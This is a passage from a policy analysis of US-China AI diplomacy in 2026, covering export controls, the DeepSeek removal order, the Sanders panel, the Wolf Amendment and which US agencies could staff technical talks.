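Reuters links the timing to domestic pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling and failed to stop Chinese companies from using data centers abroad. Reuters also notes that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before meeting Xi. The two explanations are compatible, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

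China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion" that went against the two countries' common understandings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the US enforced the rule. Trump and Xi still had a warm meeting two days later, but analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the chip curbs were among the things that could strain the détente.

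### DeepSeek in Washington, American models in China

The Department of Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have. The order, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology. The department issued it under a 2018 law on security risks in government supply chains. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not apply to national security systems, that agencies may request exceptions, and that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

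The order is dated 24 July, one day after Trump confirmed that he and Xi would discuss AI in September. The government published it on 20 October, after the New York talks and Xi's visit. Officials may have held it back to protect the talks, or the paperwork may have taken three months.

The order could complicate technical cooperation. CAISI belongs to a civilian department, so it may need an exception to run DeepSeek's models on its own systems. If it does, a joint test of an open Chinese model, one of the easier exercises for the two countries to attempt, would require either extra paperwork or a model from a different developer.

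China has not announced a matching ban on American models in its government offices, but its existing restrictions are older and broader. The leading American chatbots lack the regulatory clearance they would need to serve the Chinese public, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. China's censorship system also blocks ChatGPT, which ordinary Chinese users have no authorized way to use. Ordinary Americans, by contrast, can legally use DeepSeek, and American companies sell access to Chinese models. Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers, and People's Daily Online reports that Amazon added Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 in October.

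### Controls and talks side by side

| 2026 | Chips and models | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| January | US approves limited H200 sales to China | No AI talks under way |
| April and May | White House memo condemns distillation; US reportedly clears about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s | Leaders agree in Beijing to start a dialogue |
| July | Bessent says Chinese models build on American ones; Homeland Security signs the DeepSeek order | Officials prepare for September |
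| September | DeepSeek order remains unpublished | New York talks; leaders agree on the alert channel |
| October | Government publishes the DeepSeek order | No announced meeting on AI |
| November | New chip rule takes effect | Leaders meet in Shenzhen the same day |

The Shenzhen summit took place despite the new rule tightening US controls and China's threat of countermeasures. But there is no firm evidence that specialists held a separate session on AI in November. If they did not, the rule could be one reason. Triolo's warning was about technical dialogue, so a friendly meeting between presidents does not refute it. Beijing has suspended security talks over other disputes before. In July 2024 it halted arms control talks with Washington because of US weapons sales to Taiwan.

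There is little evidence that progress in the talks loosened the export controls. The US approved H200 sales months before the governments agreed to a dialogue. The strongest evidence for a connection comes from the week of the Beijing summit. *Anthropic urges Uncle Sam to kneecap China's AI ambitions before 2028* says that Washington had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip by then. The same article says that export controls were reportedly not high on the summit's agenda, and Nvidia had commercial reasons to seek the sales. The next major chip rule after the September agreement tightened the controls.

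The Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted much of this in July, telling readers that the US would not ease its export controls in the September talks and that its containment policy would become more obvious after the November midterm elections, according to Asia Times. The new rule appeared about two weeks after the elections, though the smuggling reports explain its timing at least as well.

The year's events don't clearly support McGuire's strategy of maximum pressure either, because the governments agreed on the alert channel before the November rule, not in response to it. So far they have mostly kept chips and safety separate, though they haven't publicly agreed to do so. The February 2027 deadline for existing data centers will be a harder test of that separation. If the US enforces the rule then and China carries out its threat, the trade officials who also run the AI dialogue will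 have to deal with both disputes at the same meetings.

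## Political and legal obstacles in Washington

The chip controls limit what American negotiators can offer. Other constraints in Washington affect whether officials can talk to China about AI, whom they can send and how much they can discuss. Many politicians object in principle to discussing AI policy with experts from a rival country, and some may worry that voters would hold such contacts against them. A spending rule also restricts the White House science office, and few officials know enough about advanced models to compare testing methods with Chinese specialists. These constraints vary widely in strength. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticized a senator for inviting two Chinese experts to a discussion, but by September he was leading talks with China.

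### Two Chinese experts at the Capitol

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, held a public discussion of about 75 minutes on 29 April on whether AI threatens human survival. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), the speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who joined online from China. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists.

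Zeng told Sanders that nobody has scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe. He said people could lose control of AI by handing over decisions to it, or because it processes information too quickly for them to notice in time that they need to step in. He also cited the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing to argue that a perfectly safe AI may be mathematically impossible. That argument is loose, since their results rule out a general method that works for every system, but not a proof about a particular system. His practical advice, to make systems as safe as possible before making them more powerful, does not depend on this argument.

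Xue spoke more about policy. He called international efforts on AI risk "fragmented" and attributed this to uncertainty about the risks, technology that changes faster than the rules, and rivalry between the leading countries. He said China regulates quickly, fixes the gaps later, and avoids heavy punishment except where there is a clear danger to the public. He admitted that the system had "weaknesses and problems here and there". He rejected the idea of an AI race between the two countries and proposed "safe zones" in which their scientists could work together on safety standards and technology. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), an account by his own institute, lists more specific proposals, including mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risks.

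### The case against the panel

In a post before the event, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals" to advise Americans on their own AI rules. He saw a greater danger in a country other than the United States setting the global standard.

Representative Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security in a Fox Business interview, according to the aggregator Particle News. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, called the panel "crazy" in an interview summarized by Fox, and pointed to China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft. The Washington Post's editorial board also opposed Sanders's approach in an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous".

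Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he thought Sanders's concerns about AI were overstated but respected them. He said Americans should discuss child safety, local effects and job losses, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in doing so.

The critics make a serious argument. They believe that the United States is in a contest with an authoritarian government that would use a lead in AI for surveillance and military power, and that China does not compete fairly. A week before the panel, Crawford and Mast (2026) accused China of trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning" through chip smuggling, distillation and remote access to American technology. Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Xue and Zeng hold posts that depend on the Chinese state, so a warning from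 them could persuade Americans to slow down while Chinese developers carried on.

Sanders had made that last fear more plausible in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the building of AI data centers until Congress passed broader rules. The bill would bind only the United States. Townhall's *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026) connects the bill with the panel and reports the view that the two guests "served to legitimize China's AI playbook". The critics could also have stressed more that a Chinese professor can address the American public from the Capitol, while no American professor could urge the Chinese legislature to slow down Chinese companies.

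In the remarks collected in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, neither Zeng nor Xue asks Washington to loosen export controls or to stop work while China continues. Zeng referred to a statement against building superintelligence that he, Xue and Tegmark had backed, and he did not exempt Chinese developers. The Post's editorial board wrote that the two men had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails, but in the collected remarks Xue mentions UN bodies mainly in a list of efforts he considers too weak.

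The Western speakers also gave the stronger warnings. Tegmark put the risk that unregulated AI would end civilization well above 20 percent, and Krueger put his own estimate above 50 percent if governments did nothing. The audience would have heard much the same message about danger without Sanders's Chinese guests, but the guests added evidence that some prominent people in China share the concern. That evidence matters to anyone who thinks American caution is pointless because China will never be cautious.

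McCormick's point about espionage is a good reason to control laboratory visits and exchanges of technical files, but it has little bearing on a livestream in which nobody shared secrets. The objection to the data center bill is also reasonable, but it is not a reason to oppose the panel, since a senator could hold the same panel and vote against the bill. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who called the proposed halt "idiocy", would presumably vote against it.

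The critics have a stronger case against Xue's claim that there is no race between the two countries. China's 2017 strategy set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Xue also said that recent Chinese rules were meant to ensure that online information is accurate and true, but did not mention that the government decides what counts as true. The panel would have been better with a skeptic on it, because an American audience should have heard someone challenge both statements.

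### Why Bessent could do what he criticized

Two weeks after the panel, Bessent himself promoted AI talks with China on television. Sanders had already responded to the criticism when asked about it, telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

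An objection to any contact with people tied to the Communist Party applies more strongly to Bessent's talks than to the panel. Bessent's counterpart, He Lifeng, is a vice premier and a Politburo member. Xue and Zeng advise the government but do not run any part of it.

The two events are better distinguished by who the speakers represented, whom they addressed and what they wanted. Bessent spoke for the president, who has the authority to conduct foreign policy, and met his counterpart in private to discuss dangers to both countries. He wanted to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, and has never suggested banning superintelligence. Sanders spoke for himself and put foreign experts before an American audience during a debate about American law. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he welcomed Trump's plan to discuss AI with Xi and asked for agreed red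 lines, assurance that models are safe and progress toward a treaty banning superintelligence.

Bessent said the American lead in AI made "wholesome discussions" possible, according to a report reposted on the blog Awesome Capital as *Bessent* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to interest conservatives in the subject, similarly said in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* that Washington must talk to China about AI "from a position of strength".

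These differences narrowed over the year. By November Bessent expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing models and keeping people in control of them, which is close to what Xue had proposed in April. In the same speech, Bessent said the two countries could show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", as reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That statement would probably have annoyed the same critics if Xue had made it at the Capitol.

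Both sides' Cold War comparisons fit the distinction fairly well. Jack Butler of The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing*, compared the Sanders approach to that of Henry Wallace, the former vice president who opposed confronting the Soviet Union in 1948. Sanders prefers the example of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who negotiated on nuclear weapons. Wallace was out of office and wanted to end the rivalry, while Reagan negotiated as president and continued it. Anyone who admires Reagan's approach has little reason to oppose Bessent's talks on principle.

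The objection on principle has not stopped official contact, but it does affect the form of that contact. A closed technical session in Shanghai would resemble Bessent's own talks, but a speech by a US cabinet secretary at a Chinese conference on global governance would be public and on China's terms. It would draw the same criticism that Bessent made of Sanders.

### What Trump rejects and what he accepts

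On 19 November, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he said next. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, says he opposed "globalist" regulation.

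The second version, which mainly covers international rules, fits his administration's conduct better than the first, which would also cover strict rules at home. The administration is evidently willing to restrict AI when it makes the decision itself. Asia Society describes an executive order of June 2026 that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. The Commerce Department also used export law that month to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

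Trump did not reject all cooperation. China's foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but the account included no agreed safety mechanism. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made the same distinction between bilateral talks and global governance in September.

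This policy is the strongest political obstacle to a prominent US role at WAIC. An American official could not support the conference's calls for shared international rules or help run a Chinese-led organization without contradicting the president. The official could still meet Chinese testers at the conference, or attend the High-Level Meeting and repeat what Trump said in Shenzhen. The policy also depends on Trump's judgment. In September he said he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and within days his government had announced an alert channel with China.

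### Voters and Congress

Polls are a poor guide to what Americans think about AI talks with China, because the best-known questions are about AI in general. Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, 70 percent expected it to reduce the number of jobs, and 74 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. Someone who wants stricter American rules may still agree with Sobolik that China should have no part in writing them.

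At the panel, Sanders cited 95 percent opposition to an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Broadband Breakfast's report does not give the sample or the question. The number may come from a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organization, in which about 5 percent of adults favored fast development without regulation. If so, it counts people with no opinion as opponents. Even an accurate figure would not show support for working with Beijing, since some respondents would rather win the race than stop it.

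Poll results on the subject would depend heavily on wording. Voters would probably react differently to "cooperating with China on AI" than to "warning each other about AI accidents", although both phrases describe the existing dialogue. Pollsters would need to ask about specific activities, and preferably mention the drawbacks, before a politician could safely rely on the results.

Leading members of both parties in Congress usually describe AI as a race with China, Axios reports, and Responsible Statecraft called Sanders the only prominent politician urging serious international cooperation at the time of his panel. But worry about the technology is more widespread than support for talks. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, calls AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and Tegmark jokes about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked witnesses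 at a House hearing whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", Newsday reports. Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have introduced bills to limit AI in fields such as medicine and banking.

Members of that coalition agree that AI is dangerous but not on whether Americans should discuss the danger with Chinese officials. Some distrust Beijing as much as they distrust the AI companies. They might accept an alert channel as a precaution and still object to a cabinet secretary attending the conference in Shanghai.

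The electoral risk falls mainly on politicians who will run again. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, and his reputation for toughness on trade protects him from some of the attacks a Democrat would face. Bessent also presents the AI dialogue as part of a package. In his November speech, summarized in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he mentioned it alongside China's promises to buy American soybeans (at least 25 million metric tons over two years) and coal (10 million). This gives farm-state Republicans a reason not to disrupt the wider relationship. CAISI's technical staff are not elected, and a quiet trip by a few of them would give an opponent little to use in a campaign.

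The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 did not immediately affect the dialogue, because the new members' terms begin on 3 January 2027. Congress does not vote on whether the talks continue. It influences them mostly through its committees, which can call Bessent to testify, demand documents and attach conditions to agency budgets. Who chairs the intelligence, foreign affairs and appropriations committees in the new Congress will therefore matter more to the talks than the general mood of the election. The appropriations committees are especially important because they write the one legal restriction aimed directly at this kind of contact.

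### The Wolf Amendment

American law gives the president wide freedom to talk to other governments. The treaty banning superintelligence that Sanders wants would need two-thirds of the Senate, but an exchange of information or an alert channel would not. The main exception to this freedom is the Wolf Amendment, a spending rule named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who opposed cooperation with China because of its human rights abuses.

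Wolf put the first version into a spending law in April 2011. It prohibited NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from using their money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company unless a new law specifically authorized the activity. The provision's full text appears in *GAO Finds that OSTP Violated Law in Talking to China*.

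John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser and head of OSTP, tested the rule within weeks. In May 2011 he and his staff took part in two official dialogues with China in Washington, one on innovation policy and one on economic and strategic affairs. He met the Chinese science minister, Wan Gang. The office spent about $3,500 on the discussions and a dinner, according to SpaceNews.

At Wolf's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, looked into the meetings. GAO's lawyers concluded in *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) that OSTP had broken the rule and violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not made available. Congress had provided no money for bilateral activity with China, so spending any amount on it violated the Act.

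The Justice Department had already reached the opposite conclusion. Its opinion of 19 September 2011, *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of the Office of Science and Technology*, accepted that Congress controls the budget but held that Congress could not use that power to prevent the president from choosing who conducts diplomacy. The opinion therefore found the rule unconstitutional as applied to some of OSTP's work. GAO's lawyers replied that they had to presume a law valid once Congress had passed it and the president had signed it.

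At a House hearing on 2 November, Holdren said the Justice Department had advised him to continue the meetings, Physics Today reports, while Thomas Armstrong of GAO explained why they were unlawful. Wolf told the hearing that "following the law is not voluntary for administration officials". He had also asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren to account, but this was a weak threat because the department had approved the meetings.

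No court settled the question. The Justice Department's opinions guide the executive branch, so a science adviser who relies on this one is unlikely to face prosecution. Congress can still respond through the budget, as it did when it cut OSTP's funding for 2012 by about a third. A similar cut would still hurt the office because it is small. The House bill for 2026 provided it with $7.965 million, according to the Space Foundation.

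### A science adviser in Shanghai

Later versions of the Wolf Amendment are less strict. Under the 2024 spending law, OSTP may hold bilateral activities if it first consults the FBI and certifies that the activity poses no risk of giving China technology or information that affects national or economic security. OSTP must also certify that it will not knowingly involve officials whom the US government has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. It must submit the certification to the appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda, main participants, place and date.

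The rule probably still applies, though Congress has to renew it with the budget. Congress carried the earlier conditions over into 2025 when it extended existing funding for the full year. The House took up the 2026 funding bill on 8 January (Congressional Record, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development*, 2026), and that bill covered spending only until 30 September 2026. A temporary extension after that date would normally keep the old conditions, while a new full-year law would set its own. OSTP's lawyers would have to check the exact text of the law funding a trip in July 2027, and it would be risky to assume that the restriction had lapsed.

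Even if Wolf's rule still applies, Kratsios could probably speak at WAIC, because the rule covers bilateral activity and a meeting with some 80 delegations is multilateral. In 2013, after NASA officials kept Chinese scientists out of a conference on planets around other stars, Wolf told the agency that his rule mainly restricted bilateral meetings, and NASA reversed the decision. China's participation in the G20 meeting that Kratsios hosted in North Carolina is consistent with this reading.

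A private meeting with China's science minister during the conference would be bilateral. For a conference opening on 17 July, the certification would have to reach Congress by 17 June, giving members who opposed the trip a month to campaign against it. The "no risk" standard would also be hard to meet for a discussion of testing methods, because some knowledge about testing can help developers build stronger models. Kratsios could rely on the Justice Department's 2011 opinion instead, but he would risk the same fight with Congress that Holdren had.

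The trade fair is a smaller problem. The rule covers Chinese-owned companies, so Kratsios could presumably look at a robot on a company's stand but should not discuss a joint project with its engineers. Arranging the visit with the Chinese hosts might also count as bilateral coordination, depending on how strictly his lawyers read the rule.

The Wolf Amendment does not name the Treasury, the State Department or CAISI, so its restrictions do not apply to them. Washington can avoid nearly all of the difficulty by choosing someone other than the science adviser as its main representative, so the amendment is a poor reason to skip the conference.

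### The offices that would staff a dialogue

A shortage of qualified people with clear instructions is harder to avoid. Asia Society names five tasks that a serious dialogue requires: testing models, judging the risks to national security, weighing the effects on industry, coordinating diplomacy and obtaining political approval. Several US agencies can do one or two of these, but none can do all five.

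| Office | What it could contribute | What limits its role |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads the dialogue; Bessent has Trump's confidence | Small staff and little history of work on AI |
| CAISI (Commerce Department) | Tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI | Cannot control releases; politically exposed |
| Energy Department and its nuclear security agency | Secret tests for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024 | Cannot share much of what it knows |
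| National Security Agency | Strong expertise in AI and hacking | An intelligence service, so an unlikely early participant |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy; helped draft the June order | Its work does not extend to most other AI risks |
| State Department's arms control bureau | Experience with escalation and crisis stability | Arms control may not suit commercial products |

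Even CAISI, the best of these resources, is fragile. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, replaced him. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its test results while the government carried out the new executive order. A Chinese counterpart could reasonably wonder whether CAISI's staff would still be in their jobs at the next meeting and whether they were allowed to describe their work.

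The June order may eventually help. It creates a secret test, run by the security agencies and CAISI, to decide when a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If the agencies learn to work together on American models, they will be better prepared to discuss Chinese ones. But the test deals almost entirely with hacking, one of the most sensitive subjects to raise with Beijing, and because it is secret, the people who run it could tell a Chinese delegation very little.

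Asia Society considers nuclear, biological and chemical risks a better starting point, where the Energy Department has the most relevant experience. The department's specialists have tested Anthropic's models and helped develop a filter that recognizes dangerous nuclear questions, and the filter's developers are sharing the method with other companies. Because Washington already allows companies to share this method, it would be easier to discuss abroad than secret test results, although the department would still have to approve each detail.

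The shortage of staff limits the dialogue more than the Wolf Amendment does, and probably more than public opinion. Critics can make a meeting unpleasant, but they cannot stop the president from holding one. Without specialists, however, the delegations may be unable to compare any tests when they meet. Mistrust is also part of the problem, as Asia Society acknowledges, because officials who distrust Beijing will hesitate to send their best people to the talks.

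Trump could fix much of this without Congress. He could name one official to run the technical side, borrow a few specialists from CAISI and the Energy Department, and give them written instructions on what they may share. A team of five or six would be enough for a first session in Shanghai or anywhere else. A lasting program would need more money for CAISI, as well as career staff who stay on when administrations change. The State Department post of the envoy who helped lead the Geneva talks disappeared with the last change of administration, and the next is due in January 2029.
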